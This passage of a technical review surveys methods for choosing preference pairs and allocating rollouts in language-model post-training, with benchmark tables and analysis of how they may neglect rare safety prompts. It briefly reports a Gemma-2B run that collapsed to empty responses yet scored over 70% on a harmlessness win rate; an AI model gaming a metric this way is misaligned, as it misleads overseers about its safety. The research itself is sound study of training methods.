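Melikidze and colleagues ran each rule on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. They also trained a reward model on the same pairs and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The downstream score is the DPO model's average on four benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. The starting scores were 0.506 downstream and 0.290 on RewardBench 2.

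| Selection rule | Downstream gain | RewardBench 2 gain | Judge's score, preferred response | Judge's score, rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |

### Why the two best responses make a poor pair

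Double Thompson Sampling is good at finding strong responses, but it compares them with other strong responses. In the example, the Bradley–Terry model gives A only a 55% chance of beating B, so the outcome is nearly random, and DPO trains the model away from a good answer whichever response loses. A has a 99% chance of beating D, so that comparison would almost always train the model away from a bad answer. A low-regret rule avoids D because every comparison that includes a bad response adds to its regret.

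InfoMax's problem is instead that it mostly selects small, older models, whose quality is erratic and therefore hard to predict. Its verdicts help the reward model a little more than random ones do, but even its preferred responses are mediocre, and DPO gains almost nothing from them.

A wide gap between the paired responses seems to matter more than adaptivity for the downstream score. One baseline always pairs responses from a 32-billion-parameter and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It had the highest downstream gain, +0.137, without using a judge or a bandit. Its reward model did badly, however, gaining only +0.100, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in the pairs.

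With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better downstream scores than 60,000 pairs from random selection or the standard bandit rules. This requires fewer judgments, but not necessarily fewer generated responses. Generating 30 responses for each of 10,000 prompts takes 300,000 responses, whereas random selection needs two per prompt, or 120,000 for 60,000 prompts. A smaller pool of models would reduce the number of responses. With the five largest and five smallest models, DRTS still gained 0.090, compared with 0.112 for the full pool in the same test. With only the 15 largest models, the gain fell to 0.017, probably because there were too few bad responses to reject.

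Some of the headline gains shrink when results are averaged over five random seeds. DRTS averaged +0.114 downstream and +0.277 on RewardBench 2, and DeltaUCB averaged +0.101 and +0.282. Both methods still beat random pairs downstream, but their advantage in reward modelling nearly disappears. The gains also depend on the training algorithm. DRTS beat random pairs by 0.081 under DPO, but by only 0.035 under IPO and 0.015 under SimPO. In a separate test of SimPO, the standard deviation between seeds was also 0.015.

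### One pair for every prompt

Every prompt gets exactly one judged pair, so these experiments do not test whether a rule would neglect rare or hard prompts. Melikidze and colleagues leave prompt selection to future work. Their diversity analysis counts how often each rule selects each of the 30 models, but does not measure how the data covers different kinds of situations.

The judge scores truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, but not harmlessness. The honesty instructions assign a score of 3 out of 5 to a response that declines to answer. If the judge followed these instructions literally, it could prefer a working guide to making weapons over a refusal. DRTS and DeltaUCB would make this problem worse, because they look for the widest gap in predicted reward and would tend to select this pair.

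The judge model seems safer than its instructions alone would suggest. Melikidze and colleagues tested it on RewardBench 2, where it scored 0.931 on safety, the highest of its six subset scores. A selection rule could still do worse on safety than on average, but they report no safety scores by rule. For reward models trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs with five seeds, the safety score had a standard deviation of 0.036, compared with 0.011 for the overall score, so a single run per rule could easily miss a moderate difference in safety.

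### Choosing prompts as well as pairs

According to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Mehta and colleagues (2023) were among the first to formalise active learning for preference training. Their method actively chose the prompt and one response, and drew the other response at random. Das and colleagues object that a judge would almost always prefer the chosen response to a random one, so the verdict would reveal little. Melikidze and colleagues found nearly the opposite for DPO, where predictable verdicts made the best training pairs. A verdict that is informative about the reward function isn't necessarily a good training example for the model. Muldrew and colleagues (2024) chose both prompts and pairs with a heuristic based on the model's uncertainty about its own responses.

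Das and colleagues, who proved that random prompt selection can fail badly, also tested their alternative, Active Preference Optimization, on real data. They used a pool of 5,000 pairs from IMDb film reviews, and the task was to write positive text. A reward model trained on the 5% of the pool chosen by their method was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. They then used reward models to train two small language models, one with 10% of the pool chosen by their method and the other with a random 40%. The model trained with their method won 60% of the comparisons between the two.

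They repeated the experiment on Anthropic-HH (the HH-RLHF dataset used in the AdaBoN tests), with 2,000 pairs for each method, and again won 60% to 40%. But they had weighted the pool towards pairs with nearly equal rewards, a setting in which they expected random selection to do badly. These pairs made up 56% of the pool, compared with about 43% of the pairs they had sorted. They used the same reward model to sort the pairs and to evaluate the final models, and they do not report harmlessness separately.

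The version of the method in these experiments also isn't adaptive in the usual sense. The original uncertainty measure weights each past comparison by an estimate based on the judge's verdicts. This version drops the weights to save computation, so a developer could choose all the pairs before collecting any verdicts. The experiments are therefore evidence for covering the feature space well, as the optimal designs by Scheid and colleagues do, but not for choosing pairs based on earlier verdicts.

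The size of the budget may matter too. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) tests prompt selection on IMDb by choosing only 175 of 1,000 prompts, on the grounds that informative comparisons are most valuable when labels are scarce. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, used datasets of 10,000 examples and found almost no benefit from active selection. Their method first picks the prompts with the highest entropy,

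$$H(x) \approx -\frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \pi(y_m\mid x),$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_M$ are the model's own responses. It then picks the pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the model's probabilities. As written, the entropy adds up over all the words in a response, so it tends to favour prompts that get long answers. It also measures variation in wording rather than in safety. A model that always complies with the weapons request, but phrases the instructions differently each time, could have high entropy without ever producing a refusal.

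One of the three settings was harmlessness, with data from Anthropic-HH. The table shows how often the trained model beat its starting point, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Random selection beat active selection in all three cases. With other judges the results were mixed, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long with active selection. However, when a reward model called Beaver was the judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks under random selection and none under active selection. That loss varied widely between seeds because only some runs collapsed.

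After 500 steps in one Beaver run, Gemma-2B gave an empty response to every test prompt, yet its win rate was above 70%. An empty response is harmless but doesn't help someone who has taken an overdose. High harmlessness win rates in these experiments are therefore weak evidence that a selection method handles dangerous prompts well.

Oh and colleagues also select pairs with large gaps but gain little. Their candidates all come from the model in training, so the pool may contain few wide gaps to select, whereas Melikidze and colleagues choose among 30 models of very different quality.

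### Preference variance and the pass rate

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, report a clearer benefit from choosing prompts. They sample several responses to each prompt, use a reward model to estimate the probability $P$ that one response beats another, and calculate the variance of $P$ over all pairs. Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on all of them.

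Their example of a prompt with high variance is a question about how to hack a computer, because responses range from full compliance to refusal. That sounds reassuring for safety, but it depends on the pass rate. Suppose that all refusals are equally good, all harmful answers are equally bad, and the reward model always prefers a refusal. Then $P$ is 1 or 0 for a mixed pair and 0.5 for any other pair. A fraction $2p(1-p)$ of pairs are mixed, so the variance is

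$$2p(1-p)\times 0.25 = \frac{p(1-p)}{2}.$$

This is proportional to the variance of a pass-or-fail verdict, so the method favors middling pass rates, as several rules in reinforcement learning do. Its value is 0.125 at $p = 0.5$. The value for the disguised weapons request, at $p = 0.02$, is 8% of that, and the value for the cleaning question, at $p = 0.999$, is 0.4%. As with pilot samples, the estimated variance is zero if no refusal turns up.

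To justify the method, Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of its variance. The cube root makes this limit loose. If the constant is the same for all prompts, the limit for the weapons request is still 43% of the limit at $p = 0.5$, and the limit for the cleaning question is 16%. A prompt with low variance may therefore still be useful for training.

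### Do difficult pairs help or harm?

The case for giving hard prompts more samples assumes that the resulting data is useful. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that difficult preference pairs can make a model worse. They measure difficulty with the DPO loss,

$$-\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)},$$

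where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses, $\pi_0$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The margin $m$ is positive if training has raised the probability of the preferred response by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. To score a pair, they train models on a random half of the data that doesn't include it, and average the loss over three such models.

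Dropping the hardest half of an UltraFeedback dataset raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. In a test on another dataset, reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't prevent the decline in performance from training on them, which suggests that mislabelling doesn't explain it. Larger models could use more of the difficult data. The best share to keep was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion.

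Filtering also lowered scores on GSM8K. Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO but 14.5% after training on the easiest half. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to answers in the wrong format and partly to the loss of difficult mathematics examples. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%. The other three models also scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower than after ordinary DPO.

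Their examples show what a filter of this kind tends to keep. In the easiest pairs, the rejected response is full of giggling and bouncing, so the model can learn the preference from style alone. The pairs near the cutoff are labelled correctly but require long arithmetic, logical inference or translation from Japanese into Filipino. The hardest pairs include some that are probably mislabelled. Removing everything above the cutoff to get rid of bad labels would probably also remove correct but unusual examples, such as advice in Wolof about an overdose.

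*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) ranks pairs by the margin $m$ under an already aligned model and keeps those with the smallest margins. Because the loss falls as the margin rises, Gao and colleagues rank pairs by essentially the same quantity, but they keep those with the largest margins. Another important difference is that they score a pair only with models that haven't trained on it.

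A fixed filter also ignores changes during training. In *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*, Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025) tracked 16 pairs over 30,000 steps and found that the pairs' relative difficulty shifted. Their method uses a contextual bandit to choose which pairs in each batch to train on, based partly on the model's internal state. The bandit's reward combines the improvement in loss from one batch to the next with a bonus for pairs that have a large margin and an improbable preferred response. The method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.0 to 12.4 percentage points over the baselines. A pair that the bandit skips early can still be chosen when it comes up again, but the preference for large margins makes the bandit less likely to choose pairs for dangerous prompts on which the model keeps moving in the wrong direction.

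Other filters remove pairs in which different criteria favor different responses. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found explicit conflicts between criteria in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback examples. Training on the 30% of the dataset with the most agreement between criteria beat training on all of it. The paper treats conflicts mainly as a data quality problem, which is reasonable for truthfulness and helpfulness. But if a developer added harmlessness as a criterion, a pair containing a refusal and detailed weapons instructions would have a real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. The filter would tend to discard that pair, even though it is one of the most useful for safety.

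A preference for clear pairs is compatible with the finding by Tong and colleagues that hard mathematics questions need more samples, because a hard prompt doesn't always produce a difficult pair. The model rarely refuses the weapons request, but once the developer has a refusal, a competent judge can easily tell it apart from a set of instructions. Extra samples make a refusal more likely, and a rule such as DRTS could then pair it with a harmful answer, provided the refusal has the highest predicted reward.

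A difficulty filter applied afterwards could still remove that pair. In Gao and colleagues' method, a pair gets a high loss if models trained on other pairs in the dataset don't learn to rank it correctly, possibly because the dataset contains few similar pairs. Each model that scores one of the five Wolof messages would have trained on only about two of the other four. The message might then look too difficult for the model when it is only too rare in the dataset. A developer could check this by writing more prompts of the same kind, retraining the scoring models and seeing whether the loss falls.

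## Experiments on rollouts in reinforcement learning

Few of the preference experiments varied the number of responses per prompt. Researchers have tested this much more directly in reinforcement learning, where rollouts take up much of the compute and a group whose rollouts all get the same reward wastes all the compute used on it. Nearly all of these tests use mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. The methods differ mainly in how they handle uniform-reward groups: some discard them, some try to avoid generating them, and some keep sampling until the rewards differ.

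### Discarding uniform-reward groups

DAPO, a training recipe that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, includes a step called dynamic sampling. It draws a batch of prompts, generates the same number of rollouts for each, and drops every group whose rollouts all receive the same reward. It repeats this until it has enough groups with mixed rewards to fill a training batch.

Each update then contains more signal, but the dropped rollouts still use compute. Kim and colleagues compared DAPO with ordinary GRPO on four Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They counted how many rollouts each method needed to reach a target accuracy, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks. Their version of DAPO generated rollouts for three times as many prompts as it trained on. In six of the eight settings it needed 1.2 to 2.6 times as many rollouts as GRPO, and in the other two it never reached the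 target. On the largest model, a training step took 453 seconds with DAPO and 248 with GRPO.

Xiong and colleagues object that dynamic sampling also neglects hard prompts, because groups for hard prompts are the most likely to contain no acceptable rollout. With eight rollouts, the disguised weapons request would pass the filter only 15% of the time. But under ordinary GRPO, the model also learns nothing from the groups that DAPO drops. If prompts arrive in random order, the model therefore learns from the same mix of easy and hard prompts under both methods, and DAPO only increases the number of useful groups in each batch.

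The results by difficulty mostly fit this argument. Xiong and colleagues tested their trained models on 5,000 problems from a hard training set, sorted by how often the untrained model solved them in 16 attempts. The table shows percent accuracy. Its last row is their own method, which keeps sampling until a prompt has enough acceptable and unacceptable responses or reaches a cap.

| Training | Never solved (984 problems) | Up to 20% (3,082) | 20–50% (870) | Over 50% (63) |
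|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 8.9 | 29.5 | 61.5 |
| GRPO | 34.1 | 46.4 | 65.0 | 68.7 |
| DAPO | 34.9 | 46.5 | 65.2 | 55.8 |
| Balanced sampling | 36.7 | 48.3 | 65.8 | 71.5 |

In the three harder groups, DAPO is within a point of GRPO. On the easiest problems, it scores 12.9 points below GRPO and also below the untrained model. The drop from the untrained model may not be real, because every problem in this set had been solved only once or twice in 16 earlier attempts. The model was therefore probably lucky on the 63 problems it then solved more than half the time, and 61.5% overstates its starting ability. The gap with GRPO isn't affected by this, but it is based on only those 63 problems.

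Dynamic sampling may work less well for rare prompts. In *Manifold Bandits*, McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and dynamic sampling did poorly on benchmarks of Chinese mathematics problems, which are less well represented in the training data. They suggest the cause is DAPO's original implementation, which keeps the first mixed groups and skips the rest when a round produces more than the batch needs. This can filter out uncommon problem types.

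It isn't obvious why this would hurt rare types more than common ones, because in a randomly ordered dataset every type would lose the same share of its prompts on average. A small type is more likely to disappear completely, though. If the surplus is a third of the prompts in one pass through the data, a type with two prompts loses both about 11% of the time, while a type with 200 almost never loses them all.

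### Avoiding them by prediction

Nguyen and colleagues' method, VIP, uses their Gaussian process to predict pass rates before generating any rollouts, then divides the rollouts among prompts by the variance rule. They tested it on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using two training algorithms and an average of 8 or 16 rollouts per prompt. They measured accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions.

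In 24 comparisons with uniform allocation, average accuracy rose in 19, fell in three and stayed the same in two. In the most striking case, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with RLOO scored 9.7% on AIME 2024, up from 3.4% with uniform allocation. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 tries rose in 20 comparisons, but fell from 45% to 34% in one.

These numbers are noisy, partly because each competition has only 30 problems. With Dr. GRPO and uniform allocation, the same small model solved 34.6% of AIME 2024 problems at least once after training with 8 rollouts per prompt, but only 24.0% after training with 16. There is no obvious reason why more rollouts would hurt performance, so chance alone can probably produce differences of ten percentage points.

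A comparison with simpler rules raises the same doubt. Giving more rollouts to prompts with low predicted accuracy brought the RLOO model to 6.8% on AIME 2024. A rule called "inverse variance", which appears to do the opposite of VIP, brought it to 4.9%. VIP and its apparent opposite both beat uniform allocation, so the uniform run may simply have been a bad one. VIP did beat both simpler rules, and it also helped outside mathematics. On Bamboogle, a benchmark where the model answers questions with a search tool, it raised the share of exact answers from 20.0% to 23.2% with Dr. GRPO and from 10.4% to 17.6% with RLOO.

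### Avoiding them with pilot samples

Kim and colleagues' Pilot-Commit measures pass rates with pilot rollouts instead of predicting them. If more prompts pass the pilot than fit in the batch, it keeps the extra ones in a buffer for up to four steps, whereas DAPO discards its extra prompts immediately.

GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many rollouts as Pilot-Commit to reach the target accuracy when each trained prompt received 64 or 128 rollouts. The ratio fell to between 1.0 and 1.4 with 16 rollouts per trained prompt, because the pilots then take up more of the budget. The 1.9 figure comes from the 14-billion-parameter model, where the target was Pilot-Commit's own best score. Pilot-Commit saved compute there but did not produce a better model, because GRPO also reached that score by the end of its run, while Pilot-Commit reached it about a third of the way through training.

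Kim and colleagues also varied the lower threshold, the pilot pass rate below which a prompt counts as too hard. Accuracy was highest when prompts had to have a pass rate of at least 0.125. It was slightly lower with no threshold and with a threshold of 0.375, which removed borderline prompts that were still useful for training. Hard prompts can thus be a poor use of compute if the goal is average accuracy, though the differences were small.

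### Avoiding them by scheduling

The scheduler in *CERO* works by varying how often each prompt reappears. The experiments trained three models on half of the same 17,000-problem dataset, with 256,000 responses each. One control kept the scheduler's timing and group sizes but assigned them to randomly shuffled prompts, which isolates the effect of the scheduler's choice of prompts. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

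| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2 | 43.3 | 40.2 |
| Knapsack RL | 29.5 | 44.7 | 41.8 |
| Same schedule, shuffled prompts | 29.2 | 43.9 | 40.2 |
| *CERO* | 32.8 | 45.4 | 41.8 |

Three runs of the scheduler on the smallest model had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so the gain of 2.6 over GRPO is probably real. The leads of 0.7 and 0.1 over Knapsack RL on the larger models could easily be due to chance.

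The evidence for adapting the number of responses used per round is also weak. A version that used 512 responses in every round scored 1.1 points lower than the full scheduler over three runs, which is not much more than the variation between runs. The full scheduler was also never more than 1,920 responses ahead of this even pace, which is less than 1% of the budget.

*CERO*'s data on which prompts the scheduler chose are more useful for the question of neglect. Prompts with a predicted pass rate between 0.4 and 0.6 entered a round 1.72 times as often as under random selection, while those in the lowest and highest ranges entered about 0.65 times as often. An average problem got about 30 rollouts over the whole run, so one that stayed at either extreme would get about 20. With 20 rollouts instead of 30, the chance of finding at least one acceptable response to the weapons request falls from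 46% to 33%, and the chance of finding a failure on the cleaning question falls from 3% to 2%.

This is a real reduction, but far from the complete exclusion that a pilot threshold can cause. The scheduler also treats a prompt without any results as middling if its starting counts of passes and failures are equal. Its preference for middling prompts therefore also favors some prompts with few results, which helps coverage.

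### Spending more on hard prompts

Xiong and colleagues instead keep sampling when a group shows no signal. They argue that the signal is often there but the sample is too small to show it. Their main evidence is that the share of problems solved rises from 26.5% with one try to 81.3% with 256.

This is good evidence that the model can sometimes solve a problem after failing it eight times, but it doesn't show that a practical budget would recover most of the missing signal. If the model solves a problem once in 256 tries on average, it has only a 12% chance of producing a correct answer within 32 rollouts, the cap in their experiments. Some of the rare successes may also be lucky guesses, since the judge checks only the final answer.

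On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the balanced version of their method averaged 47.6% accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. GRPO averaged 45.3% with four rollouts per prompt, 46.1% with eight and 47.3% with 16. The balanced version used roughly eight to ten rollouts per prompt, so the fairest comparison is with GRPO at eight, which it beat by 1.5 points.

On three other models, the method beat four-rollout GRPO by 1.1 to 1.3 points, but the two did not have the same sampling budget in those comparisons. Each training step took 2.8 times as long as with four-rollout GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.6 times as long on the 7-billion-parameter model.

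Another version stopped once it had enough acceptable responses, without looking for failures. It scored 46.1%, no better than GRPO with eight rollouts. Late in training, acceptable responses were easy to find, so this version stopped early on most prompts. But the balanced version began using more rollouts again after about 300 steps, because the model had improved so much that failures were hard to find. Of all these experiments, this comparison comes closest to showing that looking for rare failures makes a model better.

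However, the experiment doesn't cover failures as rare as the one in the cleaning question. Before training, Xiong and colleagues removed every problem that the base model failed 16 times out of 16 or solved more than six times out of 16. This filter would have had a 72% chance of removing the weapons request, and would certainly have removed the cleaning question. The experiment therefore concerns problems that started out moderately hard, some of which became easy during training.

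Within that range, the method helped more on harder problems. On a training set of problems solved only once or twice in 16 attempts, its lead over four-rollout GRPO grew from 2.3 to 3.6 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 1.3 to 2.6 points for the larger one. In the results by difficulty, the method beat GRPO by 2.6 points on problems the untrained model had never solved and by only 0.8 points on those the model had solved 20–50% of the time, while accuracy on the easiest problems did not fall.

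Knapsack RL, by Li and colleagues, also gives prompts different numbers of rollouts, dividing a fixed budget according to each prompt's estimated value. In *CERO*'s tests, it beat GRPO by about 1.5 points on the two larger models and trailed it by 0.7 on the smallest. There, 48.7% of its groups were mixed, compared with 57.3% for the scheduler. On Qwen3-4B, its average accuracy was lower, but it solved more of the test problems at least once in 16 tries, 67.1% compared with 65.5%.

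### When hard prompts take too much

Xiong and colleagues also tried sampling in proportion to $1/p$, without extra weight on the gradient. The average reward per prompt was similar to that of their milder rule, which samples in proportion to $1/\sqrt p$. But the average reward per rollout eventually fell, because the batch filled with failures on hard prompts while easy prompts got too few rollouts.

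The gap between the two averages is a handy diagnostic. Suppose there are $M$ prompts, and prompt $x$ gets $N_x$ rollouts with average reward $r_x$. The batch reward averages over rollouts and the prompt reward averages over prompts:

$$r_{\text{batch}} = \frac{\sum_x N_x r_x}{N_{\text{total}}}, \qquad r_{\text{prompt}} = \frac1M\sum_x r_x.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$(r_{\text{batch}} - r_{\text{prompt}})\,N_{\text{total}} = M\,\mathrm{Cov}(N_x, r_x).$$

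Xiong and colleagues write this without the factor $M$, which is correct only if the covariance is a sum over prompts rather than the usual average. A strongly negative gap means that low-reward prompts receive most of the rollouts.

For the five example prompts (pass rates 0.5, 0.2, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.999), the prompt reward is 0.54, and so is the expected batch reward under uniform allocation. The expected batch reward falls to 0.41 under the variance rule, 0.26 under the $1/\sqrt p$ rule and 0.08 under the $1/p$ rule, which allocates 68 of the 80 samples to the weapons request.

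A small gap doesn't guarantee good coverage, though. If a rule gave all 80 samples to the prompt at 0.5, the batch reward would be 0.50 and the gap −0.04, even though the other four prompts would get no samples. Neglecting easy prompts lowers the covariance and neglecting hard ones raises it, so the two effects can cancel.

The same identity holds for any number assigned to each prompt, so a developer can also use it to check whether a category is neglected. If $r_x$ is 1 for prompts about an overdose and 0 for all others, the gap is the category's share of the rollouts minus its share of the prompts. This check requires category labels but no extra rollouts.

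### Grouping prompts by difficulty

A developer without such labels could group prompts automatically. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* sorts prompts into ten bins by pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts is correct. It moves prompts between bins as the model improves. The paper tests two methods separately.

Prompt-GDRO multiplies the gradient from each bin by a weight that grows exponentially with the bin's recent average loss, without changing which prompts the model sees or how many rollouts they get. Because it uses the average instead of the total, a small bin can get as much weight per prompt as a large one. Rollout-GDRO changes the number of rollouts per bin while keeping the mean at four. It runs a bandit for each bin, with the possible numbers of rollouts as arms, and applies a penalty per rollout that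 rises when the total exceeds the budget.

Both methods did better than GRPO on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. At each run's best checkpoint, the share of benchmark problems solved at least once in eight tries was 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points higher than with GRPO.

Rollout-GDRO took rollouts away from the bins with the lowest pass rates, so the paper's description of it as moving compute to hard prompts depends on what counts as hard. At step 300, over 80% of the 4-billion-parameter model's rollouts went to bins 5 and above, which held less than 20% of the data. (This figure probably compares rollouts per prompt, because with a minimum of about two rollouts per prompt and a mean of four, the other bins would use at least 40% of the total.) The paper defines bins 5 and above as prompts with a pass@8 of at least 50%, which is equivalent to a pass rate of at least 8%. The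 weapons request has a pass@8 of 15%, so it would have lost rollouts.

The weights in Prompt-GDRO don't simply follow failure rates. GRPO's advantages average to zero within each group, so on fresh rollouts a prompt's average loss is close to the penalty for moving away from the original model, whether its pass rate is 2% or 98%. This may explain why, early in training, the weights favoured bins with pass rates above the average across prompts.

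In a small test on the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. A simpler form of reweighting reached 37.7%, but its weights collapsed onto about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO kept weight on about 24. These results are encouraging for any category that has its own group.

Giving small difficulty bins a fair weight protects rare levels of difficulty, but it would not protect a rare safety category, because the category would not get its own bin. A prompt with a pass rate above about 25% is in the top bin, because its pass@8 is above 90%. The overdose messages in Wolof, with a pass rate of 0.6, would share that bin with the cleaning question and every mathematics problem the model solves at least a quarter of the time. If their pass rate fell to 0.3, they would stay in the same bin, and neither method would react. If it fell to 0.02, they would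 move to a low bin, but five messages would hardly affect that bin's average.

### Grouping prompts by similarity

McKenzie and colleagues group prompts by topic without human labels. They pass each prompt through the model they are training, take its representation from a middle layer, and cluster these representations. They then divide each cluster into smaller ones until no clear structure remains or the clusters become too small. The result is a tree with broad types of problem near the root and single prompts at the leaves.

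Their method fills each place in the batch by starting at the root and using Thompson sampling to choose a branch at every fork until it reaches a prompt. The sampling favours branches whose rewards are expected to vary most. After the rollouts, the method updates its estimate for the prompt and then its estimates for all the branches above it.

The tree can make the method choose rare prompts more often. Suppose one branch has 50 prompts, another has 5,000, and the method has the same belief about both. It is then equally likely to choose either branch, so it chooses each prompt in the small branch about 100 times as often as each prompt in the large one. A bandit that treated all 5,050 prompts as separate arms with equal beliefs would choose from the small branch about 1% of the time.

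McKenzie and colleagues measured what they call rarity-weighted exposure, which rises when more of the sampled batch comes from uncommon parts of the data. It was highest for the tree with fixed beliefs, lowest for Thompson sampling on individual prompts without the tree, and in between for the full method. The full method and the version without the tree learned about equally fast, and both increased the share of mixed groups by roughly 40% over uniform sampling. Here, choosing prompts only for their learning signal reduced the exposure of rare clusters, and adding the tree restored some of it without slowing training much.

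No sampling strategy was best on every benchmark. The full method did well on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions unlike the training data, but did worse on several English mathematics benchmarks, so a developer who tested it only on English mathematics might have rejected it.

For safety data, such a tree would help with some rare prompts and not others. The overdose messages produce mixed results, so a branch containing them would score well. But five messages would probably be too few to form a cluster, so they would be grouped with other messages in Wolof or questions about medicines. A weapons request hidden in a word puzzle might be grouped with harmless word puzzles. Even in its own cluster, it would have only 8% of the reward variance of a prompt at 0.5, so the method would rarely choose it.

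Two features would partly make up for this. The method's uncertainty about a prompt grew the longer that prompt went unsampled, which encourages sampling it again. In the experiments, McKenzie and colleagues also generated one group of rollouts for every prompt before adaptive selection began.

They also tested a variant that favours parts of the tree close to a set of target examples, which the model never trains on. Their targets were benchmark questions, but a developer could use known safety cases instead, and the method would look for similar prompts in the pool. This requires a few examples of the danger in advance, but not a label for every prompt.

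### What average accuracy can miss

Most of these experiments judge a method by average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, with models of at most 14 billion parameters. This average can hide the neglect of many prompts. Kim and colleagues, for example, varied how easily Pilot-Commit permanently removes a prompt. The strictest setting removed about 22% of the training prompts and the loosest about 35%, yet final accuracy was similar. This is good news for mathematics, because the model evidently didn't need those prompts, but it also means that a developer could stop sampling a third of the pool without seeing average accuracy change.

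McKenzie and colleagues make the related point that two strategies can have the same accuracy on the training set while solving different problems. Only Xiong and colleagues report accuracy separately for easy and hard problems in any detail. The data on which prompts gained or lost rollouts comes mainly from *CERO* and the work on difficulty bins. All of these breakdowns use pass rates except the rarity measure, which describes what the model trained on, not how well it later did on the rare clusters.

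Average accuracy over a large pool of prompts can't reveal a failure in a rare category. If a model's pass rate on five overdose messages in a pool of 100,000 prompts fell from 0.6 to zero, average accuracy would drop by 0.003 percentage points. The standard deviation between identical runs of the *CERO* scheduler was about 300 times that drop. A separate test with a few dozen such messages would reveal the failure.

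## Experiments with safety prompts

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of eight harmful answers, just as it gets none from eight wrong answers in mathematics. This wastes compute, and in safety training it also leaves the model's harmful behavior on that prompt uncorrected. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used plain GRPO to train Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models on harmful prompts, with a reward that recorded only whether a response was safe. In half of the groups of eight, every response was unsafe.

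If every prompt had the same pass rate, it would have to be about 8%. More likely, the failures cluster on particular prompts. In a later run with a modified method, 24% of Qwen3-8B's rollouts on harmful prompts were safe. If every prompt had a 24% pass rate, only 11% of the groups would have been entirely unsafe.

On the difficult prompts, unsafe answers stayed frequent during training and grew more varied in meaning. Chen and colleagues explain this with what is left of the objective when every advantage is zero: a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$, with weight $\lambda_{KL}$, and a bonus for varied output, with weight $\lambda_H$. If all the responses within the model's reach are unsafe, the best policy under these two terms is

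$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{KL}}{\lambda_{KL}+\lambda_H}.$$

Both weights are 1, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. Suppose the original model has three possible answers, all unsafe, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The best policy then gives them probabilities of about 70%, 22% and 7%. Without the bonus, $\alpha$ is 1 and the probabilities stay the same. The bonus doesn't favour harm as such, and if the original model had a small chance of refusing, the bonus could make that refusal more likely too.

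### Eight refusals and eight harmful answers

A group of eight refusals also has zero advantages, so GRPO treats it exactly like a group of eight harmful answers, although only the harmful group needs urgent correction. Allocation rules based on the spread of rewards have the same problem. In the five-prompt example from the theory section, the variance rule gave nine samples each to the prompts at 0.02 and 0.98, and DAPO's filter discards both kinds of uniform group.

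A developer can tell prompts whose responses are all unsafe from prompts whose responses are all safe without taking extra samples, because the average reward is 0 for the first kind and 1 for the second. The rule for finding at least one acceptable response and Pilot-Commit both use this difference. Pilot-Commit defers prompts that always fail but permanently removes prompts that always pass. All-unsafe prompts are therefore neglected because the measure of learning signal is symmetric, treating both kinds of prompt the same, and a developer can choose a different measure.

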